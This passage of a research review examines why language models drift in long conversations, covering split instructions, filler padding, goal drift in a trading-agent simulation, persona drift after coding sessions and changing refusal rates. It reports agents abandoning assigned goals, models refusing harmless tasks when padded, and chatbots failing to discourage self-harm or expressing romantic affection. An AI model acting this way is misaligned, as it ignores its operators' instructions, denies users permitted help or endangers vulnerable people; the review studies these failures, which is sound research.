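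### One task given whole, split or joined

Laban and colleagues kept the task the same and changed how the user delivered it. In one of their maths problems, Jay builds 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then gives the building rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. In the joined version, a single message lists the same pieces as bullet points.

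The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per instruction. A language model played the user and chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next. The models under test were not told that more information was coming. In split conversations, the researchers scored the best answer given at any point, so the models had several chances, compared with one in the other conditions.

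Joined instructions scored 95.1 percent as high as the originals on average, while split ones scored 39 percent lower. The 39 percent figure averages the proportional losses for each model and task, so it differs from the overall fall from 90 to 65 percent. The joined condition shows that the drop did not happen because splitting the instructions lost information or made the wording too awkward. The 95.1 percent is slightly inflated, because the researchers had discarded instructions whose joined version scored below 80 percent of the original in preliminary runs. That selection cannot explain why the same pieces did so much worse when they arrived separately. The context windows were not close to full either, since every task took fewer than 20,000 tokens and most took under 8,000.

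The joined condition does not rule out several possible causes, because a split conversation has more turns and more tokens, starts with an incomplete request, and contains the model's own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to premature answers. In code and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a solution in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is suggestive, but the models chose when to answer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Answers also grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to single messages, possibly because the models kept adding to their old solutions.

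Another condition gives more direct evidence that the conversation history lowers scores. At the end of a split conversation, the user restated every piece in one message. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks with this restatement and 59.1 without it, but 90.9 when the joined list was the whole conversation. The final message contained all the necessary information, so something about the earlier conversation probably lowered the score. The cause could have been the wrong answers, the added length or the final message's statement that the earlier answers were wrong.

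Length is the least likely of these causes, since two exchanges are enough to produce the drop. In a further test, the researchers split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. The gap between GPT-4o's best and worst runs was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. These instructions were complex, and a single split might affect simpler ones less.

Answering too early is hard to classify as either learning or degradation, since it happens before there is much conversation to learn from or to weaken an instruction. It could be a habit from training on single exchanges, where the first message usually contains everything the model needs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise argue that the models misunderstand what users intend and have not lost the ability to do the task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026),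 in *Found in Conversation*, report that frontier models newer than those Laban and colleagues tested still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces.

### What a length curve cannot show

Suppose a model follows a constraint in 90 percent of its first replies and 67 percent of its fiftieth, a relative fall of 26 percent. In-context learning can produce this fall if each exchange multiplies the odds of a violation by 1.03, which is very little evidence per exchange. Degradation can also produce it if the odds of a violation grow in proportion to context length raised to the power 0.38.

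The two curves differ in between, with the learning curve at 81 percent compliance at the 25th reply and the degradation curve at 73 percent. But both were built on convenient assumptions. If repeated evidence counts for less and less, as Bigelow and colleagues found with personas, the learning curve also falls faster at first and moves closer to the degradation curve. Averaging over many models and constraints that drift at different rates would make the difference even harder to see.

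Adding more data points would not show what causes the drift, because turns, tokens, the amount of suspect content and the model's own replies would still increase together. A flat curve is also ambiguous. It could mean that nothing is happening, that the effect levelled off before the first measurement, or that two effects cancel out, as when practice with the format helps while the growing context hurts. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to change one of these quantities while holding the others as steady as possible.

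## Adding irrelevant text: effects on retrieval and reasoning

To isolate the effect of length, researchers take a problem that a model can solve and add irrelevant text to it, a method they call padding. The problem stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the added text. But the loss is not necessarily an effect of length, because even blank space is a kind of content.

### Choosing the filler

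Every kind of filler has a drawback:

| Filler | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Natural prose, such as essays or novels | Resembles the text in real contexts | Has a topic and style that may influence the model |
| Random words or numbers | Has no topic | Looks unlike ordinary text, and numbers may compete with a numerical answer |
| One sentence, repeated | Adds almost no information | Sets up a pattern that the model may continue |
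| Copies of the relevant text | Contains nothing irrelevant | Gives the model extra chances to find what it needs |
| Whitespace | Means almost nothing | Long blank stretches are unusual in training |
| Masked filler | Takes no attention | Leaves a gap between visible tokens that ordinary text never has |

The position of the filler also matters, because filler between the instructions and the question both lengthens the context and moves the instructions further from the question. *MWE-ECL* (2026), which tests whether a distant clue changes how a model interprets an ambiguous phrase, uses this layout, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of distance. Putting the filler before everything else keeps the distance constant, but it is less like a conversation, where the system prompt comes first and the text accumulates after it.

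Prompt lengths are also hard to match across models, because each model splits text into tokens differently. In *MWE-ECL*, the same filler produced a prompt of about 137,000 tokens for a DeepSeek model and 154,000 for a Qwen model. Matching prompts by character count is even less reliable when the filler is whitespace, because many models encode a run of spaces as one token.

### Padded reasoning tasks

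Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tested five models on true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, if Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, is Samantha younger than Julian? They padded each problem with irrelevant text, from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000, and varied the kind of filler and its position. Average accuracy fell from 92 to 68 percent, although 3,000 tokens was far below the models' limits.

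Competition from similar text does not explain this well. Accuracy also fell when the filler consisted only of copies of the relevant paragraphs. Extracts from unrelated books mostly did more harm than paragraphs from other problems of the same type, which look much more like the relevant text. (The researchers had left out any paragraph that mentioned the same people, so the similar text could not contradict the facts.)

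### Losses despite successful retrieval

A model might fail a padded problem because it cannot find the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They split each problem into a description and a question, put filler between them, and checked separately whether the model could recite both parts word for word. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50 variables, school maths, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and short programming problems.

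Llama-3.1-8B recited 97 percent of the MMLU problems exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays in the middle. But its accuracy on the problems fell from 63 to 39 percent when the essays were added. The table shows how many percentage points the two open models lost with 30,000 tokens of each type of filler.

| Model and task | Essays in the middle | Whitespace in the middle | Masked filler in the middle | Whitespace before the problem |
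|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, school maths | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, programs | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, adding variables | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, school maths | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, programs | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

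Du and colleagues summarize the losses as 13.9 to 85 percent across five models, which makes the result sound more uniform than it is. Llama's loss on school maths was below that range. They ran the essay and masking tests only on the two open models. They tested the three commercial models with whitespace alone and did not run the recitation test on them.

Most of the commercial models' losses were also much smaller. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 did better on school maths with whitespace than without it. A Claude model dropped from 82 to about 15 percent on MMLU. That is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required form, which is a different problem from not knowing the answer.

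Retrieval was not always perfect. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, the share of MMLU problems that Mistral recited exactly fell by 29 points. The recitation test was also run separately, with a prompt telling the model to copy the text first, so it shows that the model could find the text when asked, but not that it used the right text while solving the problem.

The last column of the table helps to separate the effect of length from that of distance, because the whitespace came before the problem and the description and question stayed together. On the task of adding variables, Llama lost 20 points in this setup instead of 48. Distance therefore seems to explain much of the loss on that task, but it explains almost none of the loss on MMLU, where Llama lost about 20 points wherever the whitespace was placed.

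### How masking works

Masking is meant to remove all distraction while keeping the distance. Suppose a prompt has a description of 100 tokens, then 30,000 tokens of filler, then a question:

1. The model numbers the tokens in order, so the question begins at position 30,101.
2. For each token of the question, the attention heads score all the earlier tokens as usual.
3. The mask replaces the score of every filler token with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of exactly zero.
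4. The description and the question divide all the attention between them, as they would in a short prompt.
5. The position numbers stay the same, so the question is still 30,000 positions away from the description.

Masking the filler has the same effect as deleting it and adding 30,000 to the position number of every later token, as Liu confirmed on a Llama model.

Accuracy fell in every task even when the filler was masked, so filler must do harm in some way other than by taking attention. On school maths, Llama's accuracy fell 19.6 points with masked filler but only 7 with visible whitespace. Competition for attention can't explain why hiding the filler made things worse, so the gap that masking leaves in the token numbering is a likely cause.

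### Neutral and contradictory text

Liu's retrieval study is the main evidence against a pure length effect. Each context contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ends with a request for the code. Neutral filler consists of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler repeats the target sentence with a different code and one of 51 nouns in place of "river".

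With neutral filler, four of the five models were right at least 97 percent of the time in contexts of up to about 4,000 tokens. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, dropped to 91 percent at 2,048 tokens. The result for 32,000 tokens comes from one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy stayed between 96 and 100 percent. When competing statements filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent.

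Most of this drop in accuracy came from direct contradictions. Liu drew the nouns at random, so some of the competing statements gave a different code for the river. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right at least 97 percent of the time when no statement gave a second code for the river, and 25 to 52 percent of the time when at least one did. Statements about the codes of other things made almost no difference. At 32,768 tokens, contexts contained an average of about 50 wrong codes for the river.

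Nothing in the context shows which of the river's codes is the right one, so even a model that found every statement could only guess. An accuracy of 11 percent among dozens of contradictory answers is therefore not clearly a failure of retrieval, which weakens the case that competition makes models lose track of the evidence. The experiment does show that neutral text is nearly harmless for a simple search.

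Liu also measured attention mass, the share of attention that falls on the target statement, in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the drop in the right answer's probability, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2 to 8 percent.

The comparison somewhat favours attention because the contexts were all between 512 and 2,048 tokens long, so length varied only fourfold. The gap was similar between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens on two of the models, but that is also a fourfold range. In contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance, so it mostly distinguished contexts with contradictions from those without. Liu also did not change the attention directly to test whether accuracy would change.

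The relation between attention and performance has a threshold, a finding that is more useful for the degradation explanation. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely fell until attention to the statement dropped to about 35 percent, roughly half its level in a short context, and then it fell quickly. If instructions work the same way, a system prompt could lose much of the model's attention before anyone noticed a change in behaviour.

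### Why masked filler is a poor control for length

In Liu's retrieval test, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with all three neutral fillers, from 96–99 percent to 48–54 percent.

The long gap between visible tokens probably causes the loss under masking. A real conversation of the same length has no such gap, so the masking result does not show that length alone would cause a loss.

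These grounds are not enough to dismiss all of Du and colleagues' masking results. Liu repeated their test with MMLU questions on two other models and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent on MMLU without filler, 57.5 percent with visible neutral filler and 53.9 percent with masked filler, so most of the loss from masking was absent when the filler was visible. Nobody ran the visible version at 30,000 tokens, so we don't know how much of the larger losses would also be absent with visible filler. The harm also depends on the model. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost much less from masking in the retrieval test.

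### What remains of the length effect

Whitespace hurts reasoning even without masking. It lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score to 36 percent at 4,096 tokens, while neutral text of the same length lowered it by less than two points, so most of the loss must come from something specific to whitespace. This may also explain some of the losses that Du and colleagues found with whitespace.

Tests with natural prose are therefore more informative. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before maths olympiad problems. The five models they tested were much more capable than those in Liu's study, but all lost accuracy. The losses ranged from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 9.8 points for gpt-oss-120b.

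The content of the filler seemed to matter little here. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the accuracy of the two models they tested changed by half a point or less. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models wrote briefly that the plays were irrelevant and then continued with the problem.

The models wrote shorter reasoning with Shakespeare in the context. gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as many reasoning tokens per problem. In Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, most of the reduction came after it had reached a first answer, when it would normally check its work.

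In one test, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue with different amounts of filler in the context. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21 percent of the time with no filler, 26 percent with 128 tokens of filler and 46 percent with 16,000. The reasoning so far was identical in each case, so the longer context itself made the model more likely to stop.

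Training explains part of this effect. After Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on problems with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, it reasoned at nearly its normal length even with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare added. But the added text still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. Unfamiliarity with such text seems to explain the shorter reasoning better than it explains the errors.

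Irrelevant text has less effect on easier problems. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on school maths with up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the problem came last, after a series of solved maths problems, accuracy stayed between 86 and 100 percent. Many models can solve these problems with little checking, so any reduction in checking may have had little effect on their accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues likewise found that most of the loss was on problems of medium or high difficulty.

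Moving the problem to the middle could lower accuracy far more, depending on the filler. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems around it, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96 to 8 percent, but with news and Wikipedia text, the model did as well in the middle as at the end. Across the first five models, 76 percent of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 percent at the end. The models often seem to have answered a surrounding problem instead of the one they were asked, which is interference.

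Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, and interference does not easily explain its results. Even when the added text was unrelated prose, the model scored 30 points lower at 64,000 tokens with the relevant text in the middle than with it at the end. At 8,000 tokens, the gap was only 4 points. Length can therefore hurt performance without competing content, though three of the five models tested this way showed almost no such effect.

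### From accuracy to drift

These studies measure accuracy, and a maths problem has no default answer for the model to return to. Adding irrelevant text to a maths problem therefore cannot test whether the model returns to its default behaviour when an instruction's influence weakens. A model might make more arithmetic mistakes late in a conversation and still keep the formal tone its system prompt specifies.

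Some of the errors Levy and colleagues found are closer to drift. As the context grew, models more often failed to answer "true" or "false" as the prompt required. When told to reason before answering, several increasingly gave the answer first. These failures to follow instructions happened in single prompts with no earlier replies to imitate, so they fit degradation or training mismatch better than in-context learning, although the models date from 2023.

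The results on competing text are harder to apply to conversations. Contradictions are common in conversations because users change their minds, but a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, so the model has a way to choose between them. Liu's contexts provided no such way. In SEQUOR, models followed a replacement constraint about as well as they had followed the first one. Gao and colleagues likewise tested hard distractors in question answering and left dialogue to future work.

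The length of a model's reasoning can change a great deal with little effect on accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues placed one unrelated exchange before a hard science question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74 percent fewer reasoning tokens, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare reduced its reasoning by only 16 percent. Length cannot be the whole cause, since the much shorter text had the larger effect. The model may have taken the earlier reply as an example. On the olympiad problems, however, Shakespeare shortened the reasoning more than the unrelated exchange did.

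Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text to every user message. GPT-4o still got all 12 right when the test stopped after 142 turns, and a DeepSeek model did after 200. This supports the view that models can find early information in a long chat. It is weak evidence about whether the original instructions keep influencing the model, because GPT-4o often repeated the facts in its replies and so always had a recent copy in its context.

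## Adding irrelevant text: effects on goals, personas and refusals

Researchers have also added filler to contexts and measured changes in models' goals, personas and refusals, which are closer to drift than changes in answer accuracy. In a trading simulation, filler caused little drift unless it replaced the model's own replies. Filler had clearer effects on personas and refusals, but those effects are hard to explain by a loss of attention to instructions.

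### A trading agent that has to change goals

Arike and colleagues used their stock-trading simulation to test whether an agent can return to its assigned goal after pursuing a temporary one. In the system prompt, they told the agent to minimize its portfolio's carbon emissions, but first to maximize profit, ignoring emissions, until the fund managed $5 billion. After that, the agent had to buy stocks based only on low emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody told it when the fund reached $5 billion, so it had to keep checking.

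The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, or about 2,900 to 91,000 tokens on average. Each agent ended this phase with more than 95 percent of its portfolio in high-emission stocks. The researchers then measured its behaviour over the next ten quarters, with 20 runs for each length. In one version of the test, emails and news articles during these ten quarters urged the fund to put profit first.

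The researchers scored failure to sell as well as drift in purchases. The failure-to-sell score is the share of the final portfolio in high-emission stocks minus the same share in an undisturbed run. An agent that ends with 70 percent in these stocks, compared with 10 percent in the undisturbed run, scores 0.6. Neither score can fall below zero, so random differences between runs can only raise the average, and very small scores are weak evidence of drift.

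All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, mostly by failing to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters even without the emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for purchases in all its 240 runs and only occasionally kept stocks that it should have sold.

Forgetting the goal does not seem to be the main problem. After 64 quarters, one Claude 3.5 Haiku agent correctly described both phases, including the switch to low emissions, and then said it was choosing stocks purely for growth. Kruthof's models also restated constraints that they then broke.

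### Separating the length of the history from its content

A longer profit phase puts more text between the system prompt and the agent's decision, but it also contains more examples of the agent buying high-emission stocks. To find out which matters, Arike and colleagues ran four ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a system.

| What the agent sees in place of its own profit phase | Result |
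|---|---|
| One user message that repeats a single token until it is as long as the original history | Much less drift in nearly every case, with only a slight increase as the message gets longer |
| The same user messages, but with random strings in place of the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results | Drift grows with the number of random replies |
| The profit phase of another model | Small changes, mostly not statistically significant |
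| No history, but the same portfolio | Almost no effect on purchases, and no clear increase in drift with the length of the phase |

Filling the context with one repeated token is the most direct test of degradation. If the system prompt loses influence as the context grows, the agent should drift about as much after the repeated token as after a trading history of the same length. The agent drifted much less, even though emails and articles kept pushing it towards profit during the test. The only exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

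This result only covers filler averaging up to about 39,000 tokens, because the researchers left out the 64-quarter phase due to its cost. All the filler came in one message, so the experiment tested the effect of more tokens but not of more turns. A single repeated token may also be unusually easy for a model to ignore, so other text of the same length could take more attention from the system prompt.

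The random replies did cause drift, and Arike and colleagues conclude that the agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier replies. But the score for purchases counts uninvested money as drift. An agent that copies random strings cannot call the tool for buying stocks, so it gets a high drift score without adopting the goal of profit. The experiment shows that an agent's own meaningless replies can disrupt its work, but it is weaker evidence that agents keep pursuing profit because they imitate their earlier profit-seeking replies.

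The statistical support is also weak. For each model, the researchers correlated the drift in each ablation with the drift in the original test. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89 for random replies and from −0.48 to 0.77 for the repeated token. Each correlation uses only five phase lengths, so it has to be above about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Only the correlation for GPT-4o's failure to sell, at 0.89, passed this threshold. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that most of the correlations were not significant and call the result "only suggestive evidence". Also, two measures that both rise with phase length will correlate, whatever causes them to rise.

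Swapping the models' histories had a limited effect. GPT-4o mini drifted less at every length when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history instead of its own. When Sonnet continued GPT-4o mini's history, it invested less in low-emission stocks than in the undisturbed run. It had never done so after its own profit phase. Yet GPT-4o mini still drifted far more than Sonnet. Both histories show an agent pursuing profit, so their different effects may come from how the agents reasoned. Arike and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's reasoning contained more reminders of the final goal.

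### When earlier replies protect the goal

In-context learning can also make an agent more consistent. When the agent had a single goal from the start and the system prompt stated it emphatically, emails and articles caused very little drift over 30 quarters. Arike and colleagues suggest that the agent kept repeating its earlier purchases, which already served the goal. In the test with a temporary goal, the earlier purchases served profit, so repeating them went against the system prompt.

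With a less emphatic prompt, agents drifted towards whichever goal the emails favoured. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was low emissions and the emails argued for profit, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goals were reversed. If the system prompt had only lost influence, the agents should have returned to the same default in both cases. However, the scores probably overstate the drift, because the undisturbed runs always used the more emphatic prompt and part of the difference may come from the prompt's wording.

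All four models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found newer models largely robust in the same simulation, but they often drifted when they continued a weaker agent's history.

### Real coding sessions compared with filler

An agent's goal is in its system prompt, but a chatbot's usual manner comes mostly from training. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether long sessions with coding agents change this manner. Volunteers donated 57 sessions, and the main comparison uses one with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps (single actions, such as running a command).

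The researchers copied the session at 12 points and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They discarded each copy after the model answered, so the question could not influence the rest of the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scores 3 if it disclaims personal preferences, as assistants often do, and 0 if it names a favourite without qualification.

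For comparison, the model answered the same questions after filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The filler is placeholder text in the style of "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page, and not natural prose. The drift gap is then:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83. A positive gap means the model sounded less like a typical assistant after the real session.

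Across five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of +0.30 or more. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to +1.00 for Kimi K2.6. Kimi's figure is the least certain because the researchers tested it at only one point, with five answers per condition. DeepSeek V3's gap at a single point changed from −1.00 to +0.44 when they collected 125 answers per condition instead of five and used a different provider.

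The two contexts have the same number of characters, so length is unlikely to explain the gap. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models had no gap. The real session therefore changed how the models talked about themselves without making them worse at simple questions.

A model's manner can change even when the gap is near zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the real session, so it sounded like an assistant both times. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 and 0.93, both near the bottom of the scale. Either Opus 4.1 states its preferences freely in any conversation, or the filler changed its manner as much as the real session did.

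### What the persona gap measures

Some models changed almost immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but a gap of 0.68 after 25, and Opus 4.1 had no clear gap in the first 1,500 steps. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap had already appeared a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly.

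Instructions fading over a long session can't easily explain such an early change. In-context learning could explain it if the first few messages are strong evidence about the kind of conversation. For instance, if they resemble a working session between colleagues, the model may start to talk like a colleague. The change would then level off because later messages add little new evidence.

The main comparison cannot show what happens as a context grows, because the models read only about 30,000 characters of the session, or roughly 7,500 tokens of English. The 12 points therefore mostly compare different excerpts of similar length. The researchers also tested complete sessions, where the gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end. But the confidence interval runs from −0.17 to +0.18, and the average gap across sessions was only 0.165, so the gap could have doubled or disappeared without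 the test detecting it.

The assistant's replies in the main session also came from Claude. A model from another company therefore read Claude's replies as if they were its own, so its gap shows how readily it adopts another model's manner. It may drift more or less in a conversation containing its own replies, but the researchers did not test this for all 23 models. On the same target model, sessions from Claude Code caused a gap about twice as large as sessions from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The style of the earlier replies may explain the difference, but the sessions also came from different users working on different tasks.

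Shuffled text from the real session and text from an unrelated session changed the answers about as much as the original session did, so the session's details mattered little. This is consistent with in-context learning about the general type of conversation, since a shuffled coding session is still recognizably about coding. Interference is a less natural explanation, because the model's manner comes mostly from training and the context may contain no instruction for the session to interfere with.

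When five judge models scored answers from across the sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 depending on the judge. A test that needs no judge gives firmer evidence. The researchers asked for a single line of code with no introduction or formatting, and checked the answers automatically. Four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. The instruction was in the last message, so its distance from the answer cannot explain the difference.

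Newer models vary even more. The gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, larger than any in the main comparison, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1, and +0.01 for GPT-6.

### Filler can change the persona too

Ding and colleagues also found that real sessions lowered the score by 0.68 compared with an empty context. The drop was only 0.20 compared with placeholder text. If the two figures are comparable, placeholder text alone lowered the score by about 0.48, roughly 70 percent of the total change.

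Measuring only the difference between the real session and the filler would miss most of this change. If degradation from length had caused the 0.48, the model should have returned to its default manner, but it moved away from it. This may be because pages of mock Latin were rare in its training data, or because the filler, which keeps the session's pattern of turns, gives the model examples of assistant turns that don't sound like an assistant.

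### Refusals that rise in one model and fall in another

Hadeliya and colleagues measured refusals with AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful requests and simulated tools. Their main test placed up to 200,000 random tokens after the request. They chose the easiest version of the tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would be more likely to come from this padding.

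GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell slightly, then jumped as the padding approached the model's maximum context length.

A general weakening of safety training does not explain the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals, but another form of degradation could raise its refusal rate while lowering Grok's. Suppose the padding makes the agent's response depend less on what the user asked. A model that usually refuses would then refuse less often, and one that usually complies might refuse more often. If Grok's rate halved, both models ended at about 40 percent, which fits this idea. If it fell to 10 percent, Grok ended up refusing less often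 than GPT-4.1-nano, which the idea does not explain. The idea also does not explain why GPT-5's rate stayed steady.

Many of the refusals may have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent with the same padding, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A confused agent might decline any task, so a better measure of caution would be the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. That difference should grow if the agent has become more cautious, and stay the same or shrink if it is only confused.

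For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the request than when it came after. Padding after the request separates the request from the agent's first action, so this result fits either a loss of attention to distant text or a lack of training on long distances.

### Why filler is also evidence

Filler is supposed to add length without teaching the language model anything. In the Bayesian model of learning, this requires every piece of filler to be equally likely in both kinds of conversation. Even small differences in likelihood add up over many turns. If each filler turn is 1 percent more likely in a casual conversation than in a formal one, odds of 99 to 1 against a casual reply become even after about 460 turns. This would look like a slow effect of length, although the language model would be learning from the filler.

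Nonsense can also be informative because users rarely follow a request with thousands of random words in an ordinary conversation. The random padding that Hadeliya and colleagues used includes recognizable words such as "COMMAND" and "BUFFER", which might suggest a technical fault or an attempt to manipulate the model. Either inference could make a model more likely to refuse. Models that draw different conclusions from the same text could change in opposite directions, even if length had no effect on them.

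The type of padding also mattered for GPT-4.1-nano. Fiction reduced its scores on harmful tasks the least, followed by Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on related subjects, then random tokens. A list of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore reduced them the most. The amounts of padding were the same, so these differences must come mainly from content. Grok 4 Fast's scores, however, converged to a similar level with every type of padding somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, which looks more like an effect of length.

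The effect of filler also depends on who appears to have written it. Nonsense from the user is evidence about the user, but in the assistant's turns it is an example of how the assistant replies, and the model may continue in the same way. In the trading simulation, the repeated token from the user had little effect, while the random strings that replaced the agent's replies caused drift.

A filler experiment is therefore easier to interpret when the filler has no effect. If behaviour stays the same, neither the added length nor anything the model learned from the filler had much influence, unless their effects cancelled out. If behaviour changes, either could be the cause. So the repeated-token result is stronger evidence against degradation than the changes in refusal rates are for it.

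Experimenters can reduce the problem by testing several very different kinds of filler and looking for changes that occur with all of them. They can also keep the assistant's real replies and put filler only in the user's messages, so that the model has no nonsensical replies to imitate. But all these fillers would still make the conversation unlike those in training, so a change common to all of them could come from that mismatch instead of a loss of attention.

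## Experiments that vary content and length independently

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors, here the conversation's content and its length. It can therefore show whether length does more harm when the conversation also contains material that causes drift, which a filler experiment cannot show.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers test the assistant told to write formal English. They prepare conversations of 10 or 40 exchanges in which the user's messages are either all casual or all neutral. They end every conversation with the same question and count how often the reply is informal. All the figures in this example are invented.

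| | Neutral messages | Casual messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exchanges | 5% | 15% |
| 40 exchanges | 8% | 35% |

With neutral messages, the extra length adds 3 percentage points of drift. In short conversations, casual messages add 10 points. If the two effects added up, long casual conversations would drift 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 percent of the time. They actually drift 35 percent of the time. The 17-point difference is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the other. Length adds 20 points with casual messages and 3 with neutral ones, which gives the same 17-point difference.

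Researchers can't detect the interaction between content and length if they vary only one of them. If they tested only neutral filler, they would find a length effect of 3 points and might conclude that length hardly matters, while testing only long conversations would give them a content effect of 27 points.

Part of the interaction comes from measuring drift in percentage points. In the Bayesian model of learning, each influence multiplies the odds of drift. Length multiplies the odds by 1.65 with neutral messages, and casual messages multiply them by 3.35 in short conversations. Applying both multipliers gives a drift rate of 23 percent, whereas adding the two effects in percentage points gives 18 percent. This leaves about 12 of the interaction's 17 points unexplained.

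### Why dose has to be a third factor

Learning from the extra casual messages in the long conversation could easily produce the interaction, even if length does not make the model more susceptible to such messages. The short casual conversation contains 10 casual messages and the long one contains 40. If 10 casual messages multiply the odds of drift by 3.35, then 40 equally informative ones would multiply them by about 126, which would put drift at 87 percent even if length had no effect.

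To separate dose (the number of casual messages) from length, the researchers need a conversation of 40 exchanges with 10 casual messages and 30 neutral ones. If the model drifts in 18 percent of such conversations, the larger dose caused the entire interaction. If it drifts in 35 percent, the 30 extra messages in the conversation with 40 casual messages made no difference, and the same 10 casual messages caused more drift in a longer conversation. At 24 percent, length would account for 6 points of the interaction and dose for the other 11.

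Even this comparison changes the share of casual messages, from all of the user's messages to a quarter of them. Share is dose divided by length, so changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others. Researchers can still test several combinations. If only the share matters, 10 casual messages out of 20 should cause as much drift as 20 out of 40.

*DelusionEval* separates dose from length statistically. It replayed chats from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, adding up to 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. With all 350 added, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent.

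The researchers then accounted for how often the same behaviour appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies. Relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic affection, still rose by about 6 points with each additional 100 messages, and delusional behaviour rose by about 4 points. Discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points, while length had no clear effect on sycophancy or help with harm.

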